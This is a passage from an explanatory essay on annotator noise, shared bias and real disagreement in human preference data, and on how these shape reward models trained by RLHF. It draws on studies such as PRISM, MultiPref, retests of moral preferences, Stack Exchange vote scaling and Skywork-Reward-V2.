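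The shifts in win rates are better evidence. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, so chance should move its win rate by only about one point, but the observed shifts had a standard deviation of 1.9. Crowd annotators' choices also matched verbosity and structured formatting more closely than experts' choices did. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had an AI model mark the more verbose response in each MultiPref pair and measured how well this matched annotators' choices, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They split each pool's labels into two sets. Both crowd sets scored 0.37, and the expert sets scored 0.30 and 0.32. For structured formatting, the scores were 0.25 and 0.26 for the crowd and 0.22 and 0.23 for the experts.

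Noise would not give nearly the same result twice, so the members of each pool share these leanings. The two pools also share most of the leaning with each other, since using experts reduced the association with length by only about a sixth. Part of that association may exist because the longer responses were better.

Jha suggests that reward models inherit the disagreements between pools on individual items, but did not train any reward models to test this. The only test of this kind used AI judges, which agreed with the crowd 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts. The conjecture seems too broad for reward models. A reward model averages over similar responses to different prompts, so disagreements without any pattern should average out as noise does. A systematic difference, such as the crowd's stronger preference for longer responses, would remain.

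### Answers that may not be preferences

So far, every label has counted as somebody's preference, even if a mistaken one. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some labels are not preferences at all. It starts from survey research by Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that when people answered the same political question months apart, their answers on several issues were barely related. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

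Other answers express a view the person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so the wording can change the result. People choose differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate, though both mean the same thing. An annotator who had never thought about how a chatbot should discuss a divisive celebrity might judge a neutral reply balanced one day and evasive the next.

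Even annotators with settled views can misread the task. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, so asking them twice won't reveal the problem, and averaging their labels mixes answers to two different questions. If most of the pool reads the word one way and the developer meant the other, the result is a shared bias.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in PRISM, where some participants scored an identical response to an identical prompt more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as views formed on the spot, based on their own reading of each case. Because they selected the cases for inconsistency, the proportions don't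 show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

Their main experiment used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. Where a person had rated at least five prompts on a theme, the researchers divided the variance of those ratings by the variance expected from a random selection of the same person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means the person rates prompts on that theme similarly, while a ratio near 1 means their ratings vary as much within the theme as across random prompts. The filter removes the half of annotators with the higher average ratios.

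The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between a person's ratio and their average rating was −0.65. To see how this affects labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and used a threshold of 50 to decide whether the majority considered it harmful. They report that filtering out the less consistent annotators flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points.

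The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing one half moves the whole pool's average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points. The paper's appendix lists 17 prompts whose labels flipped when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but it doesn't show how these counts give 18.6%. Five votes on a divisive prompt often split three to two, so some labels would probably also flip between two random halves of the pool.

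### Whether inconsistent answers cancel

A defender of averaging can reply that answers with no preference behind them are random and cancel out. Like the answers of the careless annotators that Liu and colleagues modelled, they shrink score gaps without reversing them. Such non-attitudes remain a problem in a large dataset only if they lean in one direction.

Ghafouri and colleagues think that shared errors survive any amount of data, because the less consistent annotators in PluriHarms were also the more permissive ones. But random ratings on a 100-point scale average about 50. If most prompts in a dataset deserve a higher rating, people who answer at random will seem permissive without leaning in any direction.

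The ratio also measures variation across different prompts, not across repeated ratings of the same prompt. Suppose five prompts about drugs range from a history question to a request for a recipe. One annotator rates all five at 90, and another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The second annotator's ratings vary more and have a lower average, although each annotator might repeat their own ratings exactly a week later. The correlation could therefore come from annotators who judge case by case rather than annotators who have no view.

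A smaller test in the same paper is more informative because it compares prompts that make the same request in different words. When annotators rated two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% gave them ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual differences almost entirely cancelled out. For two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% gave ratings that far apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The change in wording shifted the average by 15 points, and recruiting more people like these annotators wouldn't have closed the gap. A critic could object that the first reactor prompt does sound more reckless, since it mentions ignoring alarms.

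The two cases had nearly the same amount of inconsistency but very different effects on the average. In a third pair, about executives at Goldman Sachs, both prompts averaged 6.2. Three pairs are too few to establish how often inconsistency leans one way, but they show that counting inconsistent answers is not enough to tell whether it does.

Filtering by this ratio can also remove real opinions. An annotator who distinguishes between a history question and a recipe may be more careful than one who doesn't, but is more likely to be removed. Someone who considers every prompt about drugs harmless would stay, so the filter removes people for how they judge rather than for having unusual opinions, and it leaves a stricter pool. Age, education, politics and the other traits the researchers examined explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, which suggests that the filter doesn't exclude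 any particular demographic group. But people in the same group can still disagree, and the filter may favour one side.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. For routine work, they recommend showing each annotator 5–8% of their items a second time. This is a better test than the ratio because it identifies people who change their answers when they see the same item again, without penalising those who treat different cases differently. A developer who removed the inconsistent annotators would still have the consistent ones, many of whom may consistently disagree with each other.

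## The view that disagreement is often real

Consistent disagreement between people is a different problem from mistakes. In the variance formula, individual taste contributes t²/m to the error, which shrinks as a developer adds annotators (m), while the spread of tastes, t, stays the same. With a million annotators and t = 2, a developer can estimate the population's average leaning almost perfectly, but a typical person's own leaning will still be about two points away from it. Pluralists, who want AI systems to serve people with conflicting preferences, accept that averaging finds the average, but object that it removes information instead of error when those preferences are stable.

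### The pluralist case

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, complain that fitting a model to the average preference "treats human variation as noise instead of signal". They think developers need that signal for a practical reason, because knowing how values differ helps them let users adjust a system within set limits. Their moral reason is that many societies value the acceptance of competing values for its own sake. Someone could accept the first reason without the second, agreeing that the variation is informative but still wanting a public chatbot to follow one policy for everybody.

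Sorensen and colleagues describe three alternatives to a model that gives the average answer. Suppose a user asks whether parents should read their teenagers' messages. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers. A steerable model answers from whichever perspective the user specifies, and a distributional model gives each answer as often as people in some population would. Each has difficulties. For example, somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable for the Overton-pluralistic model, and a distributional model will repeat a population's harmful opinions along with the rest. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, keeps the three categories but recommends that researchers also specify whether the judgements that count are those of a whole population, a country or a subgroup.

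Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) raise another objection to pooling in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, which is that when a developer combines preferences without recording who holds them, one group's habits can be mistaken for universal human preferences. This objection applies to shared bias as much as to differing preferences.

These arguments matter for preference data only if much of the disagreement in it is stable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, claim that it is, and that most disagreements between annotators come from individual leanings rather than mistakes. If most disagreement is noise instead, averaging loses very little.

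### Telling taste from noise

Suppose two populations compare the same pair of responses, A and B. In one, everyone is undecided and picks A half the time. In the other, half the people pick A 90% of the time and the other half pick it 10% of the time. The pooled labels are split evenly in both cases, so a pooled reward model that fits them gives A and B the same score. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of that even split more precise.

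Pooling the choices into an even split loses much more information in the divided population. Someone who knew which half each person belonged to could predict 90% of that population's choices, while a pooled model can't do better than 50%. In the undecided population, knowing who is choosing wouldn't improve predictions at all.

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, explain why training doesn't reveal the difference. They prove that a reward model fitted to comparisons estimates a single annotator's distribution of preferences, provided the annotator chooses as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. If the labels come from a divided population, the model in effect treats them as the choices of one undecided person.

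Asking people the same question twice separates the two cases. Let p be the probability that a given person picks A, and suppose that the person's second answer doesn't depend on the first. The two answers match if the person picks A twice or B twice, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². Two different people drawn at random agree with probability P² + (1 − P)², where P is the average of p across the population. The average of p² exceeds P² by exactly the variance of p, and the same is true of 1 − p, so

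$$\text{agreement with oneself} - \text{agreement with others} = 2 \times \text{variance of } p$$

In the undecided population, both kinds of agreement are 0.50, so the difference is 0. In the divided one, people agree with themselves 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 of the time and with others 0.50 of the time. The difference is 0.32, and the variance is half of that, 0.16. This matches the variance calculated directly, since everyone's p is 0.4 away from the average and 0.4² = 0.16.

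Dividing the difference by the rate at which two people disagree gives the stable share of disagreement. For the divided population this is 0.32/0.50, or 64%. The remaining 36% is noise from people departing from their usual choice one time in ten.

The method makes people who remember their first answer look too consistent, and people who change their minds between sessions look noisy. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a stable difference may also come from two readings of the task instead of two preferences. The method can't detect shared bias, because such bias moves everyone's p in the same direction.

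*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports near-chance agreement about creative writing and concludes that a majority vote on it depends on which annotators took part. This would be true whether the annotators had no clear preferences or had clear preferences that conflicted. The paper also recommends modelling the distribution of preferences and identifying types of annotator, but this would help only if each annotator's preferences were consistent.

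### What people do when asked again

The clearest retest data come from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), in which 82 people judged which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

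The researchers designed three of the six pairs to be controversial. The table gives the results for these three. Self-agreement is estimated from the published averages and spreads, assuming each person answered about 20 times.

| Pooled split | Usual answer given | Agreement with oneself | Agreement with others | Stable share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53–47 | 86.4% | 80% | 50% | 59% |
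| 63–37 | 85.8% | 79% | 53% | 54% |
| 72–28 | 87.9% | 82% | 60% | 56% |

The first row is close to a real case of the divided population. One patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited longer. The other would gain 20 years and could work more hours afterwards, but was obese. The pooled choices were almost even, yet people gave their own usual answer 86.4% of the time. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score only about 59% on this measure, so indecision can't explain the result.

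The researchers chose these pairs to divide people, so the figures don't show how common such divisions are. On the three uncontroversial pairs, at least 99% of choices went to the same patient and people almost never changed their answers. People may also hold firmer views about who should receive a kidney than about which of two chatbot responses is better.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with more people. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, these 404 departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is not just random noise because it depends on how hard people find the decision. But random noise should also increase with difficulty,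 since under the Bradley–Terry model a person who slightly favours one option will often choose the other. Knowing that a choice is difficult also doesn't help predict which way the person will switch.

Their evidence of drift is a better reason to doubt that all instability is noise. They fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and found that the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some participants came to rely more heavily on the factor they considered most important, which could reflect either fatigue or a considered view taking shape. If participants were forming a considered view, an annotator's early and late labels express different preferences, and averaging the labels may not represent either preference accurately.

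Keswani and colleagues also compared small models, each trained on one person's choices, with GPT-2, a language model trained on everyone's pooled choices. The pooled model made more errors predicting individuals' choices, whether their answers were stable or unstable. Real differences between people would produce this result, but the two kinds of model also differ in design, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from pooling.

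Stable differences seem to matter less in some other tasks. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence, did further annotation work, and then repeated the first round. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their labels scored 0.44 against their own earlier labels and about 0.32 against each other's. By the same arithmetic as before, stable differences account for less than a fifth of the disagreement. The true share may be higher, because people may have changed some answers after learning from the work in between.

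There is less retest data for chatbot responses. In the small three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same side 68% of the time, and slight preferences were so unreliable that the paper tested its reward model only on strong ones.

The formula can't be applied to this study because there is no figure for agreement between participants. Each participant judged responses to their own ChatGPT queries, based on their own stored memories, so no two people judged the same pair. Using a figure from another dataset doesn't work, because subtracting the 72.6% agreement between OpenAI's contractors from 68% would give a negative variance, which is impossible.

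PRISM allows a rougher check, because some participants happened to rate nearly identical exchanges more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 such pairs of ratings, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of them (20%). This again measures only how consistent each person's ratings are.

### Reading the disagreements

Without repeated questions, researchers can look at the responses that divided people and try to work out why. Zhang and colleagues did this for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The published version of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so they obtained the individual judgements and put those pairs back. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred opposite responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

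The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to draw up a list of causes, then labelled 50 more from each to check that they could apply the list consistently. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
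| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| One way of refusing against another | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

Some of the examples are convincing because sensible people could easily prefer either response. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and got one response of 356 words and another of 53. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server, while the other displayed a command prompt for the user to type into.

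But the researchers assigned these causes by reading the responses, without asking the annotators. Their agreement with each other on the causes was moderate, at 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance. Most pairs of responses differ somewhat in length, and the list of causes doesn't show how often length would also have seemed important in pairs on which everyone agreed. The method is also poorly suited to finding noise, because the responses don't show whether an annotator skipped a paragraph, and the "errors" in the table are mistakes made by the AI.

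Noise alone could produce this much divergence. If four annotators shared every preference but each accidentally chose the wrong response 12% of the time, they would split on 40% of pairs, leaving aside ties and the strength of preferences. The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggested a higher error rate, about one in five. But four annotators can also easily miss a real division. If 10% of people prefer the other response, a panel of four will include none of them about two-thirds of the time.

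In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses. These pairs are stronger evidence of real disagreement because careless clicks are less likely to explain them. But the evidence doesn't establish that most disagreements reflect individual leanings, since nobody asked these annotators the same question again.

### How reward models score divided pairs

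In principle, a pooled reward model should give a smaller score gap when the vote was close, because the gap it learns encodes the share of the vote. Zhang and colleagues at New York University tested this by training reward models on each dataset and comparing the score gaps on 500 new pairs. One model, trained to predict aggregated helpfulness ratings, had an average gap of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.22 when they diverged. The gap was 1.34 when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. The gaps on divided pairs were nearly as large as those on pairs with an agreed winner, although the gap fell to 0.86 when annotators agreed that the responses were tied.

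The researchers then checked whether a small score gap could identify the divided pairs. They measured how often a divided pair had a smaller gap than an agreed one, a figure that would be 50% by chance. Across their own models and two large public ones, the figure ranged from 40% to 49%. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's didn't fix this, but models that predict a spread of scores did better, at up to 65%.

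So the scores of these models don't reliably show where people disagree, whatever the reason. An ideal model with unlimited votes on every pair would learn a score gap of zero from an even split, but a real one is trained on only a few votes per pair and scores new responses by their resemblance to old ones. If people usually prefer detailed answers, it may score the long reply about necklaces much higher even though people are divided on this question.

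Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, looked separately at two situations in which people might disagree. In the first, a prompt has several valid answers, which leaves room for taste. In the second, the two responses are paraphrases of each other, so disagreement is more likely to be noise. The researchers asked three annotators to estimate how ten people would vote on each of 150 examples from six datasets, then compared these estimates with the predictions of a popular open reward model.

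When several answers were valid, the model's predictions missed the estimated vote share by 26 percentage points on average, and the correlation between predictions and estimates was 0.57. When only one answer was valid, the average error was 16 points and the correlation was 0.80. For paraphrases, the correlation was about the same as for responses that were easy to tell apart. This fits the pluralist account, in which reward models have more trouble with taste than with near-ties. But the estimates were three people's guesses about a hypothetical vote, and only 44 examples had a single valid answer.

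### PRISM

Most preference datasets come from small groups of annotators who follow a developer's instructions. Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to record more varied preferences, along with each participant's identity and background. All 1,500 participants spoke English, and they included British and American samples that roughly matched each country's census. Participants first completed a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI, then held up to six conversations: two on any topic, two about their values and two about something controversial.

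In each conversation, up to four of 21 language models answered the participant's opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the model they had rated highest. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a good response, and told the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer so that length would matter less. They collected 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated responses.

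The survey suggests that people agree far more about how important it is for an AI to be factual, fluent or helpful than about how important it is for it to reflect their own values. Participants rated the importance of the first three qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. They rated the importance of reflecting their values at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

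Preferences over actual responses varied too. Kirk and colleagues found groups of nearly identical prompts from different people, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven irreligious participants had asked. They report that preferences still differed when the prompt was the same. The models' rankings also changed with participants' location. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of this regional variation is probably chance, since the regional groups are much smaller than the whole sample, and even random groups of 100 people ranked the leading models quite differently.

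Another experiment supports both the averaging view and the pluralist one. Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, let each group choose its favourite model, and measured how much the wider population liked that model. Larger groups chose better, as the averaging view predicts. Groups made up only of men tended to choose models that suited everyone else less well. In the American data, groups of 100 white participants chose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but worse for people who weren't white.

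Even the most popular model in PRISM's American sample won only 45% of the time when participants saw it alongside three others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect any single model to satisfy everyone. The figure is weaker support for this than it seems, because it could arise even if everybody had the same preferences. If the best model beat each rival 71% of the time in a direct comparison and lost the rest through noise, the four-way version of the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that it would come first among four about 45% of the time. PRISM shows how varied people's choices are, but participants' first choices alone can't show how much of that variation comes from differences between people and how much from each person's own inconsistency.

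### Responses that hide the difference

Annotators can only choose between the responses they see. If a grieving user's message gets two secular replies, a million comparisons between them won't reveal who would have wanted a religious one. Annotators might all pick the better-written reply, and pick it again when retested, so the data would show no disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues at Meta investigated how often this happens. They surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose between four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. Three were curated to represent two opposing values and a balance between them, and the fourth was a language model's default reply. Most prompts concerned one of two contrasts from the World Values Survey, either secular versus traditional values or individual autonomy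 versus economic and physical security.

In every country, people's average choices clustered around the balanced position but spread widely in all directions. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, they almost always leaned towards secular values and autonomy. Only 41% of participants' scores fell in the range the models covered. If a developer samples four responses from one model in the usual way, the set includes a traditional response 15% of the time, on average, and a security-focused one 30% of the time.

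The spread among people partly reflects noise. Each participant saw only about seven prompts per contrast, if the prompts were evenly divided. With that few prompts, picking at random among the three curated responses would produce scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15 around the midpoint of the 0-to-1 scale. The models' narrow range is harder to attribute to noise, since the researchers repeated the test 20 times for each model.

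Zhang and colleagues at Meta then tested whether a model could learn any of these values from ordinary preference data. They took PRISM's prompts and had an AI judge select whichever response better expressed a given value, such as tradition. Fine-tuning on these choices hardly changed the models, and the judge preferred their responses to those of the model before fine-tuning only about half the time. The result was the same even with PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 different models.

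To fix this, the researchers asked a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets containing a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and fine-tuned models beat the original about 70% to 90% of the time. Since an AI judge supplied the preferences, the experiment does not measure how many people hold them. It does show that a preference can be missing from a dataset because no one could express it by choosing among the responses, and that more comparisons of the same kind would not have helped.

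The team used this method to build Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained 44% of their choices in their own words. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

Collecting many judgements of one prompt shows how people split on it, and comparing each person's answers across prompts helps explain why. If the people who choose a religious reply to a grieving user also choose traditional responses to questions about family or travel, the split is unlikely to be noise. Looking for such patterns can partly replace asking people the same question twice, though someone may hold a firm view on one subject that doesn't carry over to others.

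A dataset built this way will contain more disagreement than users normally encounter, because the responses differ in values by design. This makes it well suited to learning what people's preferences are, but it would overstate how often those preferences conflict when a chatbot suggests a recipe or corrects a paragraph.

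## Do reward models get better at matters of taste as data grows?

If a larger dataset averages out the quirks of individual judges, a reward model trained on it should get better at predicting what new people will prefer. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, who want to replace small groups of annotators with mass votes, tested this with forum data. With more votes, their reward models got steadily better at recognising flawed answers but did not clearly improve on tests of subjective preference. There are several possible explanations, and some fit the evidence better than the idea that there is little common taste to learn.

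### Fifteen million forum votes

The researchers trained reward models on about 15 million comparisons derived from Stack Exchange votes, starting from language models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. They used each comparison only once per model. During training, they measured the models' loss on comparisons from other sources. This loss could therefore fall only if what a model learned from forum votes also held for other judges.

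The adversarial tests pair a good answer with a deliberately flawed one, such as an answer that contains a factual error or a fluent reply that misses the question. The objective tests pair a correct answer with a wrong one, on subjects such as mathematics, programming and science. The subjective tests use votes by Chatbot Arena visitors, ratings by HelpSteer2's trained annotators, and helpfulness judgements made mainly by GPT-4.

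| Test | 1.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Loss fell steadily | Loss fell steadily | Loss fell steadily |
| Objective | No improvement on any test | Slight fall on two tests, rise on some harder ones | Loss fell on every test |
| Subjective | Levelled off early or rose | Levelled off early or rose | Levelled off early or rose |

On the adversarial tests, the loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the data reduced it by about the same proportion. On the subjective tests, the 7B and 72B models did about equally well, so making the model ten times larger didn't help much either.

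Loss can rise even if a model's rankings stay the same. Suppose a model picks the response people prefer 63% of the time. If it gives each pick a 63% chance of being preferred, its average loss is 0.66. If it makes the same picks with a score gap of 2, which corresponds to 88% confidence, its loss is 0.87, worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every pair even odds. Forum labels encourage this overconfidence because they record only which answer won. However, the researchers also rescaled the scores to fit each test, which corrects for overconfidence, and more training data still brought no improvement.

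Accuracy also appears to plateau in their smaller experiments. A 7B model trained on 800,000 Stack Exchange comparisons predicted 62.8% of Chatbot Arena votes, and one trained on 2 million predicted 63.1%. With about 16,000 votes in the test, the 0.3-point difference could easily be chance.

### What more data did to a preference for length

Wang and colleagues suspected that style was part of the explanation, so they looked at how their models treated length. They split held-out Stack Exchange comparisons by whether voters had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. Very early in training, accuracy was 82% where the longer answer had won and 57% where the shorter one had, which means the model chose the longer answer in 82% of the first group and 43% of the second.

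As training continued, accuracy stayed at about 82% in the first group, while in the second it kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. The model seems to have started with an easy rule, that longer answers tend to win, and then slowly learned what makes a short answer better. Larger models also relied less on length.

Forum voters somewhat favour longer answers, but the models' choices correlated more strongly with length than the voters' did. More data reduced this difference but did not bring the models below the voters' own level, so a large dataset can correct a bias that the models add but not one that the voters share.

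This could also explain the flat curves. If Chatbot Arena's visitors favour long, heavily formatted responses more than Stack Exchange's voters do, a model that stops overrating length will lose accuracy on Arena votes while it gains accuracy elsewhere. To check this, the researchers fitted a correction for each test, which could add or subtract points for length, lists, headings and bold type. The correction made a large difference on the Arena and GPT-4 tests, and the difference grew with training. It also revealed an advantage for the 72B model over the 7B model, except on the GPT-4 test.

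But even after the correction, more training data did not improve the results, which Wang and colleagues call an open question. On the HelpSteer2 test, the curve was already flat, and the correction changed very little. Style therefore explains some of the difference between model sizes, but not the lack of improvement with more data. However, the correction covers only four features, and forum voters could value many others, such as a friendly tone, differently from the test's judges.

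### Fine-tuning after the forum votes

Wang and colleagues tested whether the extra votes had taught the models anything about subjective preference by fine-tuning pairs of reward models on three ordinary preference datasets. Only one model in each pair had already been trained on the forum votes. The table shows how well the 72B models then predicted Chatbot Arena votes. The last column gives the gain after the correction for style.

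| Fine-tuning data | Without forum votes | With forum votes | Gain (points) | Gain after style correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 comparisons) | 62.2% | 65.5% | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| UltraFeedback (100,000) | 62.1% | 64.5% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| RLHFlow (800,000) | 67.6% | 68.3% | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The models learned something from forum votes about what Arena visitors prefer, although their direct predictions had stopped improving. Plausibly, forum training taught them to recognise many qualities in a response, and fine-tuning then changed how much weight they gave each one. The gain was smallest with the largest fine-tuning dataset, which suggests that forum votes and fine-tuning data partly teach the same things. With HelpSteer2, over a third of the gain disappeared once the test corrected for style.

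The researchers also fine-tuned versions already trained on 5, 10 and 15 million forum comparisons. Most of the benefit appeared by 5 million. Results on subjective tests fluctuated after that, although models with more forum training generally did better. In Alibaba's own RLHF pipeline, starting from the forum-trained reward model raised the finished chatbot's creative-writing score from 73.5 to 78.1. An AI judge gave those scores, so they don't directly measure whether people liked the writing more.

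These results fit a mismatch between forum voters and the test's judges. *Skywork-Reward-V2* supports the same explanation. Researchers at the company Skywork AI trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets. The one trained on 100,000 votes by Chatbot Arena visitors predicted 69.4% of new Arena votes, the best result of all. A model trained on all the datasets combined predicted only 65.5%, even though this much larger mixture included the Arena votes.

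The Arena-trained model did worse than the combined model on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models score the correct response higher when the two responses vary in style. It scored 58.4, compared with 70.2 for the combined model. A model that better predicts a population's votes can therefore be worse at judging correctness, as one would expect if the voters share a preference for attractive presentation.

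### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Noise in the test labels could also flatten a curve. A pooled model can at best predict the more popular response, so its maximum accuracy depends on how often people agree.

Suppose that in every pair, a share q of people choose the more popular response. A perfect pooled model matches a new person's choice with probability q. For OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors, who agreed 72.6% of the time, q follows from the earlier formula for agreement between two people:

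$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.726$$

$$q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2 \times 0.726 - 1}}{2} \approx 0.836$$

So no pooled model could match a new label from these contractors more than about 84% of the time, even with more training data.

The true ceiling is probably lower, because some pairs divide people more than others. If everyone agreed on 45.2% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, two people would still agree 72.6% of the time (0.452 + 0.548 × 0.5), but a perfect model would also be right only 72.6% of the time, because it could only guess on the divided pairs. With this agreement rate, the ceiling is between 72.6% and 83.6%. If agreement were 63%, it would be between 63% and about 75%.

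The ceiling also depends on how a test's designers choose the correct label. If 83.6% of people prefer one response and the label is the majority of three independent votes, a perfect model matches it 93% of the time. A score of 80% would be close to the ceiling if each label came from a single vote, but well below it if labels came from majority votes.

Noise alone can't explain why the forum-trained models stalled at about 63% on Arena votes, because other models have done much better on the same test. The most accurate model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* predicted 79.8% of those votes with only 8 billion parameters. A pooled model can reach that score only if the more popular response gets at least 79.8% of the vote on average, which means that two Arena visitors would agree at least 68% of the time.

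The same result is evidence that Arena visitors share some preferences. Wang and colleagues also found that a model trained only on votes from the mathematics section of Stack Exchange predicted Arena votes as well as one trained on the whole network (62.9% against 62.8%). Voters on the mathematics section and in Arena evidently reward some of the same qualities.

Those qualities need not be matters of taste, however, because the "subjective" tests also contain questions with right answers. In one Arena comparison, the user asked for a proof or disproof that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The claim is false, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The voter chose a response that "proved" it, while the forum-trained model scored the correct disproof 2.6 points higher, which the test counted as an error. The researchers selected this example, so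 it can't show how common such labels are, but it does show that high accuracy on Arena votes isn't the same as a good grasp of taste.

The GPT-4 test also favours the mismatch explanation. Its labels come mainly from one language model, so neither careless annotators nor differences in taste between people would explain its flat curve. The simplest account of all three flat curves is that forum voters' preferences differ somewhat from those of each test's judges. More forum votes make a model better at predicting forum votes, but after a few million, little of what it is still learning helps it predict the judges' choices.

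Wang and colleagues' defence of forum data is less convincing. They used an existing reward model to remove comparisons in which it scored the losing answer higher, and this barely helped on Stack Exchange. When they trained a new model only on the removed comparisons, it predicted about 38% of Arena votes, so reversing its predictions would give about 62%, almost the same as a model trained on the comparisons they kept. They conclude that developers should treat labels that contradict the reward model as real human preferences instead of noise. But random mistakes would produce the same pattern. If a tenth of the labels were accidentally reversed, a good reward model would disagree with most of the reversed ones, and a model trained only on those would learn to prefer worse answers.

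### Twelve million pairs that added almost nothing

*Skywork-Reward-V2* often matters in arguments about scale because it combines a very large dataset with high scores. The researchers gathered 40 million preference pairs from over 40 public sources and trained their main models on a curated set of 26 million.

In the first stage, human annotators checked labels using search engines and language models. The researchers used the results to guide AI judges, which labelled similar pairs, and trained a reward model on the growing collection. They then looked for pairs like those the reward model got wrong and had the annotators check those too, repeating the process eight times. In the second stage, reward models and AI judges sorted the remaining millions of pairs without further human help. One of these reward models was trained only on labels that people had checked.

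In an experiment on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not raise the score above that of a model trained on the small starting set, while adding curated data kept improving the score. The next table gives average benchmark scores at the start and after the eight rounds of curation.

| Training data | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 70.0 | 72.2 |
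| Curated by AI without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Curated with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| As above, with labels judged wrong reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the early dataset, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. At least on these benchmarks, the quality of the labels mattered far more than their number.

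The 12 million pairs contained hardly any human opinions, so their failure doesn't show that collecting more human opinions is useless. The researchers had reserved all the pairs with original human labels for the first stage. The 12 million came from the second stage, where the labels came from other sources, such as language models. If a few similar models produced most of these labels, their errors were probably correlated, and adding millions more labels would do little to cancel them out.

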